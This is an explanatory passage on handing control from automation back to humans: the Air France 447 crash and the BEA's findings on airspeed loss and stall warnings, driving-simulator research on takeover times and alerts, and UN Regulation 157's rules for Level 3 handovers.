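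The computers normally use the middle of the three airspeed readings. If the readings disagree too much, or the speed in use drops by more than 30 knots in a second, the computers switch to *alternate law*, which has fewer protections. Flight 447 went into a version called alternate 2B.

In pitch, this version handles much like normal law. The stick still commands how hard the aircraft pulls up or pushes over, a limit still protects the structure, and the aircraft roughly holds level flight if nobody touches the stick. In roll, the stick now moves the control surfaces directly, so the pilot has to correct any tilt. Stall protection disappears, leaving only a warning in which a synthetic voice repeats "stall", followed by a cricket sound. The limit speed markers also disappear from the speed display.

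In a conventional aeroplane the pilot can feel a stall coming, because holding the nose up takes more and more pull on the stick as the speed drops. In alternate law the A330 lacks this cue, and if the thrust is too low it can slow into a stall without any input from the pilot. Certification authorities had accepted this behaviour because the aircraft had other protections. The BEA thought this behaviour might have made the approaching stall harder for the pilot flying to notice.

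The aircraft was still quite flyable and needed small corrections in roll and almost none in pitch. The BEA simulated the first 54 seconds after 2:10 and found that, if the pilot flying had made no inputs, the aircraft would have rolled gradually to the left with little change in pitch or altitude.

The displays made this hard to see. Crews learn to look for a diagnosis on a central screen that lists faults. That night the computers detected that the airspeeds disagreed, but the screen had no message about it. It listed consequences instead, such as the loss of the autopilot and the change to alternate law. It also showed a maximum speed but no minimum, which could suggest that the danger was flying too fast.

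The flight director's steering bars were also misleading. They disappeared when the speed readings failed, but came back by themselves whenever two readings agreed. Before the fault, they had shown how to hold the cruising altitude. When they came back, they showed how to climb, at 6,000 feet per minute for about ten seconds and later at 1,400. The BEA thought the bars had probably influenced the pilot flying.

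The stall warning had a worse flaw. When all the measured speeds are below 60 knots, the computers treat the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and the warning stops. Deep in the stall, the measured speeds fell that low, so the warning stopped when the aircraft was in most trouble. Lowering the nose made the readings valid again and brought the warning back. At least twice, the pilot flying seems to have reacted by raising the nose, which stopped the warning again.

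Airbus had a procedure for unreliable airspeed, based on the fact that a suitable combination of pitch and thrust will keep an aircraft at a safe speed even if the crew cannot read that speed. The crew switches off the autopilot, flight directors and automatic throttle, sets a pitch (5° in cruise) and a thrust from memory, and then looks up more exact values in a table. They work out which readings are wrong only after that. The memorised steps applied only if the fault endangered the flight. When Air France queried the procedure in September 2008, Airbus replied that the fault did not endanger the flight in cruise, so a crew in cruise would therefore go straight to the table. Neither copilot called for the memorised steps or the table.

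### Startle, skill and awareness

The pilots learned that something was wrong from the autopilot alarm, not the speed display. The BEA attributes the first violent pull on the stick largely to the startle effect, the shock of a sudden alarm in a quiet phase of flight. The pilot flying was already uneasy about the storms and had repeatedly suggested climbing. He may also have been trying to regain some 300 feet that his altimeter showed he had lost, another false reading caused by the iced probes.

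Startle can explain a few seconds of this, but the pilot kept the nose up for much longer. The BEA found that harder to explain and did not settle on one cause. He may have been absorbed in the roll or the fault messages, or half-consciously carrying out the climb he had wanted earlier.

Lack of skill made the first seconds worse. The copilot at the controls made roll corrections that went almost from stop to stop and kept the aircraft rocking, and he pulled back on the stick far too hard for that altitude. The BEA wrote that "manual aeroplane handling cannot be improvised", and neither copilot had trained in it at high altitude. Both had done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed within the previous six months, but it was set just after take-off, in normal law and without any alarms. They had last practised approaching a stall when they qualified on the smaller Airbus A320, one in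 1998 and the other in 2004. They did those exercises at around 10,000 feet and knew the warning was coming.

The pilots' training may even have misled them. The stall procedure for take-off called for a nose-up pitch of about 12.5°, and the BEA suggests that the pilot flying remembered this figure but not that it was meant for take-off. At cruising altitude, the aircraft has little spare thrust and its normal angle of attack is only about 1.5° below the one that triggers the stall warning, so only lowering the nose would have helped.

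The crew also quickly lost track of the situation. The monitoring pilot noticed the missing speeds within 11 seconds, but then read out fault messages while the aircraft climbed. From his seat, he could not easily see how his colleague was moving the other sidestick. Neither pilot made the standard callouts about pitch and vertical speed, according to the BEA's *Safety Investigation into the accident on 1 June 2009* (2011), a summary published a year before the final report. After telling the pilot flying to descend, the monitoring pilot went back to the fault messages, probably because he took a slight drop of the nose as a sign that the problem was under control.

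Nearly a minute into the continuous stall warning, the pilot flying said "I have the impression we have speed", closed the throttles and tried to extend the speedbrakes. He seems to have thought the aircraft was going too fast. Pilots learn that shaking can mean either excessive speed or an approaching stall, but on the A330 it occurs only near a stall. The captain was in no better position to understand the situation when he returned, because he had missed the start and the altitude was close to what it had been when he left.

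The BEA's broadest criticism concerned the assumption that pilots would steady the aircraft, then diagnose the fault, then choose the right procedure. The safety of the flight rested on this sequence, in which each step depended on the one before. The copilots failed to steady the aircraft, so they could not diagnose the fault and never reached the procedure.

### Crews who kept control

The BEA examined 13 other cases in which an A330 or A340 had lost reliable airspeed readings in cruise. The autopilot disconnected every time, and the stall warning sounded in nine of them. The longest continuous loss lasted three minutes and 20 seconds, far longer than the initial loss on flight 447. All 13 crews kept control. Their altitude varied by no more than about 1,000 feet, apart from five deliberate descents after a stall warning, the largest of which was 3,500 feet.

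The crews managed this by keeping the nose at roughly its cruising attitude, or descending a little for more margin, and waiting for the airspeed readings to return. As far as the recordings and the crews' own accounts show, none carried out the memorised steps or the rest of the procedure, and four crews did not identify the problem as unreliable airspeed.

The BEA also compared the reports and statements of crews from 17 similar events, two of which were among the 13. The stall warning surprised many of the crews, who tended to think it was inconsistent with their situation. Some saw no use for the procedure because its title referred to doubtful airspeed, and they had no doubt that theirs was wrong.

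A 2003 flight by the Brazilian airline TAM more closely resembled the flight 447 accident. After at least two probes iced up, both pilots pulled the nose up, one of them with the stick fully back, and the pitch reached 13°. When the stall warning sounded, they pushed the nose down hard. They had a rough four minutes, but their altitude changed by less than 600 feet. The pilots of flight 447 were therefore not the only ones to pull up at first when startled, and the TAM crew survived because they acted on the warning.

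The BEA asked whether another crew would have done the same for each of the crew's actions. It thought that any crew would have been surprised, and that other crews might well have skipped the procedure and ignored the first, brief stall warning. None of the 13 cases it studied had a comparable long climb, but they are not a random sample because the BEA could study only events for which it had enough data.

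These events show that the takeover required restraint, not brilliant flying, and restraint is difficult in a cockpit full of alarms. Air France, Airbus and the authorities knew about earlier events but concentrated on replacing the probes. They considered the risk under control because no aircraft had strayed far from its path and a procedure existed, but they had not noticed that crews repeatedly failed to use the procedure.

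### Had these pilots lost a skill?

Flight 447 does not prove deskilling, because nobody had previously measured how well either copilot flew by hand at high altitude. If they had never practised it, they had no skill to lose, and "never-skilling" is the better term. The BEA refers to the "non-existence" of manual flying at high altitude.

The two men could more plausibly have lost their skill at stall recovery, because both had encountered stalls in basic training and rarely since. But recovering from an expected stall at low altitude takes a different skill from recognising an unexpected one in cruise.

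There are some signs that the pilots' flying skills were rusty. A 2006 internal Air France safety review described the flying abilities of some long-haul pilots, and of some pilots the airline had trained from scratch, as weak. The pilot flying had made one landing in the previous 30 days and the monitoring pilot two, fewer than the 3.4 averaged by the long-haul captains who flew imprecisely in the German simulator experiment. However, a shortage of landings shows a lack of recent practice near the ground and is little evidence of how well a pilot handles the aircraft at 35,000 feet. Many of the crews who kept control probably had similar rosters.

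A single accident also cannot show how often such handovers fail. Air France crews reported nine losses of airspeed readings between May 2008 and March 2009, and the airline found six more in its flight data after the accident. None of these 15 ended in a crash, so a crash was an unusual outcome even with this fault. The accident is much better evidence of how a takeover can fail, because the recorders preserved the order of events almost second by second.

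### What changed afterwards

The probes changed first. Air France had decided in April 2009 to replace those on its A330s and A340s, and the first batch of new ones arrived six days before the crash, but the accident aircraft still had the old type. The airline finished the replacement by 11 June. In August, following an order from the European regulator EASA, it replaced two of the three new probes on each aircraft with another manufacturer's model, and by February 2010 it had decided to replace the third as well.

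Air France also added a simulator session in summer 2009. Crews practised losing their airspeed readings in cruise as well as at take-off, flying in alternate law at high altitude, approaching a stall with the warning sounding, and landing without airspeed readings.

The BEA wanted EASA to go further and require pilots to regularly practise approaching and recovering from a stall by hand, including at high altitude. It recommended exercises in every fallback control law, so that pilots would recognise which protections they still had. It also asked for better simulators and for training scenarios that include surprises, because pilots cannot practise reacting to a surprise if they know which failure is coming.

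For the cockpit, the BEA recommended that EASA study a dedicated warning for faults such as disagreeing airspeeds, and review whether the flight director's bars should reappear without crew action. It also recommended reviewing the logic that silences the stall warning at very low measured speeds, and asked regulators to consider a visual stall warning and an angle-of-attack display. EASA had to tell the BEA how it was responding but did not have to adopt the recommendations. The Associated Press reports that the crash led to new rules for airspeed sensors and changes to pilot training.

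### The dispute over responsibility

French courts have disagreed about whether the companies committed a crime. In April 2023 a Paris court acquitted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter. It found that they had made mistakes, but found no proof that these had caused the crash. The ruling cleared them only of the criminal charges and acknowledged civil liability, according to Bir (2026), in *Air France, Airbus found guilty of manslaughter in 2009 plane crash*. Prosecutors had asked for the charges to be dropped, but they appealed against the acquittal and in November 2025 requested convictions.

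On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Air France and Airbus and fined each €225,000, the maximum. According to AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026), the appeal judges held that the first court had ignored the chain of causes that led to the pilots' actions. They found that Airbus had underestimated the seriousness of the sensor problem and failed to inform airline crews properly, and that Air France had failed to train and inform its pilots adequately. The court did not rule out pilot error, but it considered the crew insufficiently prepared and called the companies "solely and entirely responsible".

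Airbus and Air France have always denied criminal liability and blamed pilot error. Airbus cited what it called erratic behaviour and flawed decisions by the crew, and its lawyer said the ruling had nothing to do with "justice, the law, or safety". Air France noted that a court had previously cleared it. The French pilots' union welcomed the conviction, saying it would be unacceptable to blame the pilots alone and ignore the systemic failures.

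Other crews had earlier flown through the same fault, which supports the companies' argument that the pilots' actions were decisive. But those crews had not used the procedure either, which supports the court's view that the companies had not prepared pilots for the fault.

The BEA called the failure a "simple" loss of three airspeed sources that the crew probably never recognised as such, while the court called it "extremely complex". Both descriptions are reasonable, because the BEA was referring to the fault and the court to what the pilots faced in the cockpit. The BEA's finding that the crew never attempted a stall recovery is harder to reconcile with the presiding judge's statement that they "truly tried everything". The judge added that they had gone as far as their abilities allowed, which is a judgement about what one may fairly expect of them, whereas the BEA was asking what would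 have saved the aircraft.

The conviction may not be final, because both companies said on the day of the ruling that they would appeal, Airbus to France's highest court. AP reported that the appeals could prolong the case for years.

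## How long does a driver need to take back control, and what helps?

The crew of Air France 447 had a little over four minutes between the autopilot disconnecting and the crash. Drivers in takeover experiments commonly get seven seconds, and they often start out looking at a tablet. Most brake or turn the wheel within three or four seconds, but these first movements poorly predict how well the rest of the takeover will go.

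### From the alert to steady driving

A driver who has stopped watching the road must notice the alert, look up, get hands and feet back to the controls, work out what is happening, act, and then steady the car. These stages overlap. When drivers have five to seven seconds to respond, they typically look at the road within a second of the alert, touch the wheel within two, and begin braking or steering deliberately soon after.

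The later stages take much longer. In *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*, a 2024 analysis of two simulator experiments, drivers needed eight to ten seconds to settle their speed and steering, and their heart rate and skin conductance took longer still. *How should drivers’ use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?* (Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues, 2026) also cites research in which drivers took at least 15 seconds to watch the road ahead as much as they do in normal manual driving.

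Drivers put their hands back on the wheel early in a takeover because gripping it requires almost no knowledge of the traffic. Detecting hands on the wheel therefore shows little more than that the driver is physically ready.

### What a short time budget does to driving

The effect on driving quality is clearest in an experiment by Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013), in *"Take over!" How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?*. They put 32 BMW employees in a moving-base simulator, where the car drove itself along a three-lane motorway at 120 km/h. The drivers did a visual search task on a screen and were told that the automation was flawless and would alert them if they had to take over. After about 15 minutes, the car in front swerved aside to reveal a crash blocking the lane. The alert sounded at that moment, five seconds before the car would have reached the crash for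 half the drivers and seven seconds before for the others. A separate group encountered the same crash while driving manually, with no alert.

With five seconds to take back control, drivers who braked did so after 2.1 seconds on average, and those who steered did so after 2.3. With seven seconds, the averages were 3.1 and 3.7. The drivers used part of the extra time to decide and part to carry out the manoeuvre.

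Both groups handled the car roughly. Accelerations averaged 6.8 m/s² in the five-second group and 5.7 in the seven-second group, compared with 2.9 and 1.8 respectively for people driving by hand. Most drivers who changed lanes did not look over their shoulder first. The next lane was empty, but they could not have known that without looking. Three drivers in the five-second group made needless full stops or swerved onto the hard shoulder.

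Only 28 automated and 13 manual drivers were left in the analysis. The difference in acceleration between five and seven seconds was not statistically significant, but the difference between automated and manual driving was. Automated drivers who had seven seconds manoeuvred harder than manual drivers who had five, even though they had more time left after their first action, so the two extra seconds did not make up for the time spent not driving.

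### Drivers with no deadline

Most handovers on an ordinary trip won't involve a crash. For *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 drivers to take back control in a simulator when nothing was wrong. The drivers either monitored the system or read a newspaper. According to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), they were travelling at 70 mph on a normal motorway and took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to regain control. Newspaper readers took longer, and their times varied more.

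Eriksson warned that giving drivers seven seconds to take back control, a figure taken from studies of emergencies, could make them swerve or brake harshly in situations that had been safe. Stanton wanted designers to accommodate the whole range of takeover times instead of the mean or median.

The driver who took 25.7 seconds may have been in no hurry. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) similarly distinguish between how fast drivers can take over and how fast they choose to. Their meta-analysis covers 129 studies with 4,556 participants and 520 average takeover times. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The slowest average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

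To find out what makes drivers faster or slower, Zhang and colleagues compared conditions within the same study:

| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget instead of a shorter one | 1.35 s slower |
| Holding a device | 1.33 s slower |
| Eyes closed before the alert* | 1.19 s slower |
| Other traffic present* | 0.49 s slower |
| Looking at something hands-free instead of doing no task | 0.29 s slower |
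| Alert the driver could anticipate* | 0.54 s faster |
| Any alert instead of none | 0.58 s faster |
| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 s faster |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual alert alone* | 1.41 s faster |

(An asterisk marks a result from five or fewer studies.)

Drivers take longer to take over when they have more time, so a long takeover time is not necessarily bad, and a short one may just mean the situation was frightening. Drivers using a handheld device can take longer to move their arms back than to notice and understand the alert, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that drivers should not use handheld devices if they may have to take over urgently. Age had no consistent effect on takeover time. Older drivers may compensate by getting less absorbed in other tasks, or by taking over promptly even when they could wait.

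The average of 2.72 seconds probably understates how long real drivers take. Most of the studies tested the same people more than once, and people are about a second faster the second time. The averages also exclude drivers who never reacted. Zhang and colleagues say their results cannot establish a safe time budget, because crashes depend on the slowest responses.

### Designing for the slow drivers

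A car holding 130 km/h travels 108 metres in 3 seconds, 361 metres in 10 and 903 metres in 25. It would need to detect its limit about 100 metres ahead to give a near-average driver time to take over, and more than 900 metres ahead for the slowest driver in the Southampton experiment.

A few drivers take much longer than the rest to take back control, and an average hides this. Suppose, using invented figures, that out of 100 drivers, 90 need 3 seconds, eight need 8 seconds and two need 25. The average is 3.8 seconds, but ten drivers would miss a seven-second limit. Two would still miss a limit of ten seconds, the legal period in the UN rules for such cars. If 100,000 cars each made one handover a day, 2,000 takeovers a day would be late even with the ten-second limit. In each of those, a car that stopped driving itself when the limit expired would have no driver until the person took over.

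Some of those drivers would take over faster in a real emergency. But the designer can't count on this, because a driver who hasn't looked up doesn't know there is an emergency.

Liang and colleagues propose that a car should set the time budget for each takeover by predicting how long the driver will need and adding a buffer. The buffer covers the manoeuvre itself and errors in the prediction. In the ten studies they used for an estimate, the recommended budgets exceeded the typical takeover time of 2.65 seconds by an average of 6 seconds. In one experiment with buffers of three, four, five and six seconds, four seconds was the shortest that kept the collision rate within the limit the researchers had set in advance. Cameras and sensors in the seat area can supply some of the information needed for the prediction, such as where the driver is looking, but measuring what the driver has understood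 is much harder.

An adaptive budget also depends on the car detecting events far enough ahead. The car can give a driver who is reading a newspaper an extra 20 seconds before a motorway exit, but not before a crash hidden behind a lorry, however accurately it has assessed the driver's state. Unnecessarily long budgets also have a drawback, since drivers may treat a very early alert as a false alarm.

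### Real cars

Nearly all of these numbers come from simulators, and only five of the 129 studies in the meta-analysis used a real car. Drivers seem to respond faster on the road. Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, with average response times from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds depending on the manufacturer. Real danger may make drivers more alert, but the people in manufacturers' test cars are also unlikely to be typical drivers.

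A car can also give the driver far less warning than experiments do. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, a 2025 report of real-vehicle tests, describes two cars that drifted out of their lane when they reached the limits of their automation. On average, one alerted the driver 0.56 seconds before leaving the lane and the other 0.47 seconds. Hardly anyone could take over in that time, so the alert was useful only to a driver who had already noticed the drift.

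Bazilinskyy and colleagues studied how eight Dutch driving assessors, who train driving examiners, behaved in real traffic jams. Each sat in the back of a Renault Espace with a dummy steering wheel and a screen showing the road, while a hidden driver in front simulated the automation. The assessors were free to look away, but they generally kept watching, tried to work out the reason for each alert, and sometimes took over before the system prompted them to.

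This behavior is desirable, but it is weak evidence that ordinary drivers will do the same. The assessors were experts, the ride was short, and the experimenters had asked them to say aloud what they were noticing and thinking, which leaves little room for distraction. The result may be more useful as a description of competence. A driving test for such cars could check whether candidates anticipate a handover and understand its cause, as well as how quickly they take the wheel.

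### Drivers who have been asleep

A driver with nothing to do may well fall asleep, even if the rules forbid it. In *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues (2025) let 24 people sleep in a simulator during automated drives of 20, 40 and 60 minutes. To help them fall asleep, the researchers had asked them to sleep no more than four hours the night before. The car then raised the seat back, sounded a tone and told the driver by voice to take over within 30 seconds. The tone repeated every five seconds and became continuous for the last five. If the driver did nothing, the car stopped.

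People woken from the deeper stages of non-dreaming sleep made more driving errors than people who had been awake, but they did not take significantly longer to take over. People woken from the lightest stage did take longer. Measuring only takeover time would therefore have missed the impairment after deeper sleep. After deeper sleep, the drivers' brains still showed the slow electrical activity typical of sleep while their hearts beat faster, which the researchers attributed to stress. The road was straight and empty at takeover, so the results could have been much worse on a busy motorway.

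A driver woken by an alarm may not yet be fit to drive. Aviation guidelines recommend that pilots wait 15 to 20 minutes after a nap before returning to duty.

Drivers under no time pressure take minutes to resume control after a nap. In *From Sleep Mode to Drive Mode*, Diederichs, Hermanns and colleagues (2025) had nine people complete 33 simulator drives and switch off the automation when they felt ready after a nap. They took 1.5 minutes on average and about 3.5 minutes at most. At 130 km/h, a car travels more than 3 kilometres in the average time and about 7.5 kilometres in the longest. The sample is tiny, and some of these people could surely have acted sooner. But no forward-looking sensor covers several kilometres of road, so a car that lets its driver sleep has to be able to manage without that driver.

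### Better alerts

For drivers who are awake, the simplest and best-supported improvement is to use sound or vibration as well as a light. A person looking at a phone can miss a dashboard symbol, or see it without realising it is urgent. Beyond that, new kinds of alert do little to speed up the takeover. Alerts that show where the hazard is did not shorten takeover times in the studies that Zhang and colleagues combined, though they might still help drivers choose the right action. Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, in *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, similarly treat the display as a way to support the driver's decision once attention is back on the road.

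Staged alerts are a promising way to use a longer time budget. The car first warns that a handover is coming, then tells the driver to take over. In the Dutch traffic-jam experiment, participants saw an orange screen and heard a sound as they approached a tunnel, then saw a red screen if they had not taken over. This gives people time to put down a phone and look around before they have to steer. It also fits the finding that drivers respond about half a second faster when they can anticipate an alert. But neither the Dutch experiment nor the sleep experiment compared staged alerts with a single one, so they do not show how much staging itself helps.

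Researchers disagree about how far multi-stage alerts can help. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites two groups that recommend them and two others that found cases in which drivers could hardly ever steady the car in time. The latter recommend that the car stop by itself in those cases, without alerting the driver. The same paper describes drivers who pressed the brake, which counts as taking over by the usual definition, but did nothing else to avoid the collision.

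Another option is to hand back only part of the driving. Gold, Damböck and colleagues, in *Partially Automated Driving as a Fallback Level of High Automation*, suggest that when the automation reaches some of its limits, the car could keep steering and controlling its speed while the driver goes back to supervising it. This gives the driver time to catch up, provided the automation can still handle the road.

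### Do drivers lose their skill?

Years of automated driving would plausibly make people worse at driving by hand, but hardly anyone has tested this. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, found that experimental evidence of deskilling is scarce in every field that uses automation. A proper test would follow two comparable groups for a long time, one using the automation and one not, and it is difficult to get people to agree to that.

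The takeover experiments do not fill this gap. They last an hour or two, and most of their participants had driven an ordinary car that day or the day before. If manual skill does fade, their results are too optimistic for long-term users of automation. The second-attempt effect shows that people get quicker at responding to an alert, but it doesn't show what happens to their steering or their ability to spot hazards. Results from airline pilots can't replace the missing study either, because pilots' training, task and amount of manual practice differ from drivers'.

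Two limited pieces of evidence suggest how lack of practice might affect a driver taking back control. In interviews, some users of Tesla's Autopilot said they felt uncomfortable or a little scared when they went back to a manual car, which may reflect lost skill or just lost habit. In a 1958 laboratory experiment, people practised keeping a model aeroplane level and pointing straight ahead. Those who came back after one or two years were worse at first but recovered in about 15 minutes. If driving is similar, a driver who is out of practice would soon be fine on an empty road, but a handover allows only seconds, so the driver would have to take control before recovering the skill.

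Long studies of Level 3 cars may be slow to arrive. Bazilinskyy and colleagues note that some manufacturers have recently paused these systems, citing high costs, limited demand and the narrow conditions in which they work.

### Traded or shared control

All the handovers described so far involve *traded control*, in which either the car or the driver steers. In *shared control*, both steer at once. The version for cars is called haptic because it works through touch. Motors put a gentle force on the steering wheel, so the driver feels which way the automation is steering and can follow or push against it. Some lane-keeping systems already work roughly like this.

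David Abbink and two colleagues had debated shared versus traded control in front of their students at Delft for ten years, and they sharpened their positions for their 2022 paper. Abbink defends shared control. He argues that automation causes trouble when control is traded, because drivers leave the task and then have to return to it. In his view, drivers who keep their hands on the wheel as it moves stay involved, feel when the automation is uncertain, and keep practising. He cites an experiment in which the automation failed silently just before a bend. The drivers with shared control stayed in their lane, while all those with traded control went off the road.

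Joost de Winter replies that the failure was timed for about the worst possible moment, and that such failures are rare. When a person stays in the loop, their mistakes can also cause crashes. Using results from an experiment on emergency steering around a pedestrian, he supposes that the automation steers correctly in 99% of emergencies and into oncoming traffic in the other 1%. He then expects 10 collisions per 1,000 emergencies if the automation steers alone, 55 if it shares control with the driver by applying strong forces to the wheel, and 228 if those forces are weak.

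Abbink would leave emergency systems out of the comparison because they act only for a moment, in situations too fast for a person to handle, and nobody relies on them for ordinary driving. De Winter considers this an unfair change to the criteria. Abbink's argument seems stronger for handovers, because a system that intervenes for one second doesn't give the driver half an hour to lose track of the traffic. The calculation does show that shared control is a poor choice when the car is much more reliable than the person.

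Neither Abbink nor De Winter has much evidence about skill. Abbink expects continuous steering to preserve it. De Winter cites research on motor learning in which physically guiding people's movements did not help them learn and sometimes hindered them. He also suspects that switching between cars with different steering forces could make things worse. Both views are guesses about what would happen over years. The measured benefits of shared steering in routine driving are small. In one simulator study, drivers strayed from the lane centre by an average of 7.4 centimetres with shared steering and 8.7 without, but they also drove faster with it, at 113 km/h instead of 106.

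At the end of the paper, Bastiaan Petermeijer says he thinks both men chose their evidence selectively. He doubts that keeping drivers' hands on the wheel guarantees that they pay attention to the road. In a test-track study he worked on, the automation steered a car uncomfortably close to a parked one. Drivers with traded control took over, which switched the automation off. Shared control let drivers correct the car with the automation still on, but they felt the wheel resist. Drivers still preferred shared control.

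His answer is that the choice depends on how predictable the road is. Traded control is better where the car can detect its limits well in advance and bring itself to safety, because urgent takeovers will be rare. The driver should share control, or at least keep both hands near the wheel, where the limits are unclear and the traffic is complicated. This is a hypothesis, and few experiments have compared the two approaches using the same automation. Abbink himself accepts traded control once manufacturers are willing to take responsibility while the automation drives.

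Shared control avoids many handovers by keeping the driver involved in driving. It therefore cannot let the driver do something else, which is what makes Level 3 attractive. A driver who wants to read the news on the way to work still needs a car that allows time for a slow takeover.

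## How do road rules specify the handover from car to driver?

Under UN Regulation No. 157, a driver reading the news in a Level 3 car normally has at least ten seconds to respond to a request to take over. Most people in the takeover experiments would manage that easily, but a few would not, so the regulation also specifies what the car must do when nobody responds.

Regulation 157 covers Automated Lane Keeping Systems, which steer a car and control its speed for long periods without driver input. It came into force in January 2021, and the United Nations lists 57 parties to it. Before a manufacturer can sell such a system under the regulation, an authority has to approve the design based on the manufacturer's documents and on track and road tests.

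The clauses described here come from the version of *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) that took effect on 4 January 2023. The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) hosts the forum that writes these rules. Later changes are possible, since a Council of the EU paper lists Regulation 157 among those up for modification in June 2026.

### Switching on and staying available

The system is off each time the driver starts the car, and only a deliberate action by the driver can switch it on. The driver must be seated, belted and available to take over. The car must have passed its own checks and have a working data recorder, and the weather must be suitable. The road must ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic, which in practice mostly means a motorway. If any of these conditions is no longer met, the car must normally issue a transition demand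 immediately.

The car monitors signs that the driver is available, such as blinking, open eyes, deliberate head or body movements, or use of the controls. If it has not detected at least two separate signs in the last 30 seconds, it must give a distinctive warning. If the warning continues for 15 seconds, the car issues a transition demand.

If a driver fell asleep and each check took as long as the regulation permits, the transition demand would start 45 seconds later. The car could not normally begin to stop itself for another ten seconds. At 130 km/h, it would have covered about two kilometres by then. The delay is less alarming because the car would still be driving itself throughout.

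The availability check tests readiness only in a narrow sense. Level 3 lets drivers watch a film, and a driver absorbed in one still blinks and moves enough to pass. Being "available" therefore doesn't show that the driver has situation awareness.

### From the first signal to a stop

The regulation distinguishes planned events that trigger a transition demand, such as a motorway exit on the route, from unplanned ones, such as roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings. Faults also trigger a demand, and the driver triggers one by unbuckling the belt, leaving the seat for more than a second, pressing a pedal firmly or switching on the indicator.

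The demand to take over starts with a visual signal plus a sound, a vibration or both. The car's own screens must stop showing films, games and anything else unrelated to driving. This does not stop the driver from using a phone, although handheld devices slowed drivers by more than a second in the meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues. Within four seconds the demand must become more insistent and include vibration, unless the car is standing still. Meanwhile the car keeps driving. It may slow down, but it should not stop unless something like an obstacle requires it.

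If the driver has still not taken over, the car performs a minimum risk manoeuvre, no earlier than ten seconds after the demand began. It switches on the hazard lights and stops in the safest place it can reach, which may be the hard shoulder or its own lane. The manoeuvre should aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s², which is firm but well short of an emergency stop. The car may brake harder for a moment to get the driver's attention, or for longer after a severe failure. Once stopped, it cannot move off without manual input, and the driver has to restart the car before using the system again.

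The table shows three handovers in a car travelling at 130 km/h whose driver never responds. The stopping times assume steady braking at 4 m/s². The fog case also assumes that the car has already slowed to 80 km/h.

| Time since the signal | Motorway exit | Sudden fog | Severe failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | The exit is on the route, so the car can plan the signal | No notice | No notice |
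| 0 s | Signal starts; car keeps driving | Signal starts on detection; car slows to suit the visibility | Signal starts on detection; car may begin stopping at once |
| By 4 s | Stronger warning with vibration | Stronger warning with vibration | Car may already be braking |
| 10 s | Earliest start of the stop | Earliest start of the stop | Car may already be stationary |
| Standstill | About 19 s | About 16 s | About 9 s, or less with harder braking |

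The driver approaching the exit is best off. The car must signal early enough to stop before the exit if the driver ignores the signal. At a constant 130 km/h, that means signalling about 520 metres ahead, with 360 metres covered during the ten seconds and 160 metres during braking. Manufacturers can give more notice.

In fog the driver gets the same ten seconds, but without any earlier notice, and has to take over in poor visibility. The car must slow down so that it can always stop for a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane within its sensors' range. A system approved for 130 km/h needs a forward range of at least 150 metres in good conditions. The regulation pairs a range of 60 metres with 80 km/h, which gives a rough idea of how much the car would need to slow down.

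The regulation requires the car to handle sudden obstacles itself, because a car at 130 km/h covers those 150 metres in about four seconds, too little time for anyone to put down a newspaper and work out what is going on. If a collision is imminent, the car must brake, or swerve if that is at least as safe, and it may delay switching off automated driving until the danger has passed.

After a severe failure, the car may start its minimum risk manoeuvre immediately instead of first giving the driver ten seconds. The regulation's examples include losing the power supply, a brake failure and a sudden loss of tyre pressure, and the manufacturer must declare in advance which failures will have this effect. The driver can still take over while the car is braking, but the car will be damaged and may no longer meet the regulation's other requirements. Drivers therefore have the least time to take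 over when the car is hardest to drive, a problem similar to the one Bainbridge described in control rooms.

### The 2022 amendments

The original regulation limited these systems to 60 km/h in a single lane, so they were useful mainly in traffic jams. In June 2022 the UN forum adopted amendments that raised the speed limit to 130 km/h, allowed lane changes and added provisions for stopping safely, according to *UN R157* (2022), an entry on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules.

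A system may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes during a minimum risk manoeuvre, because a car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway endangers everybody behind it. The car normally waits three seconds after starting the manoeuvre before it begins to change lanes. It must signal with its indicators instead of its hazard lights, and should aim not to make an approaching vehicle brake harder than 3.7 m/s².

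The amendments also allow ordinary lane changes, such as overtaking a slow lorry. The car should avoid starting a lane change if it will have to issue a transition demand before finishing, so that the driver doesn't have to take over halfway between two lanes.

The ten seconds are the same at every speed, but the car travels 167 metres in that time at 60 km/h and 361 metres at 130 km/h. The driver also has more to take in at the higher speed, because traffic in the next lane may be closing quickly from behind.

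### What counts as having taken over

When no transition demand is active, the driver can switch the system off with a dedicated control that is hard to press by accident, provided the driver is controlling the steering. The driver can also switch it off by steering firmly enough, or by braking or accelerating with a hand on the wheel.

During a transition demand, taking hold of the wheel is enough to take over, if the car confirms that the driver is attentive. Drivers count as attentive if their eyes are mainly on the road ahead, their eyes are on the mirrors, or their head movements are directed mainly at the task of driving. The manufacturer specifies how the car confirms this and must supply evidence for its method. The regulation sets no minimum for how long the driver must have been looking.

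The regulation's test for a completed handover is better than checking only for hands on the wheel, which would let a driver take over while still looking at a tablet. But drivers in experiments touched the wheel long before their speed and steering were steady. Under the regulation, a handover can be complete before the driver understands why it was needed.

The car cannot then switch to ordinary lane-keeping assistance by itself. This rules out, at least as an automatic step, Gold, Damböck and colleagues' idea that a car could keep steering while the driver goes back to supervising it. The rule is probably there because a driver who feels the car steering may believe it is still fully in control. The drawback is that the driver has to take back all of the driving at once.

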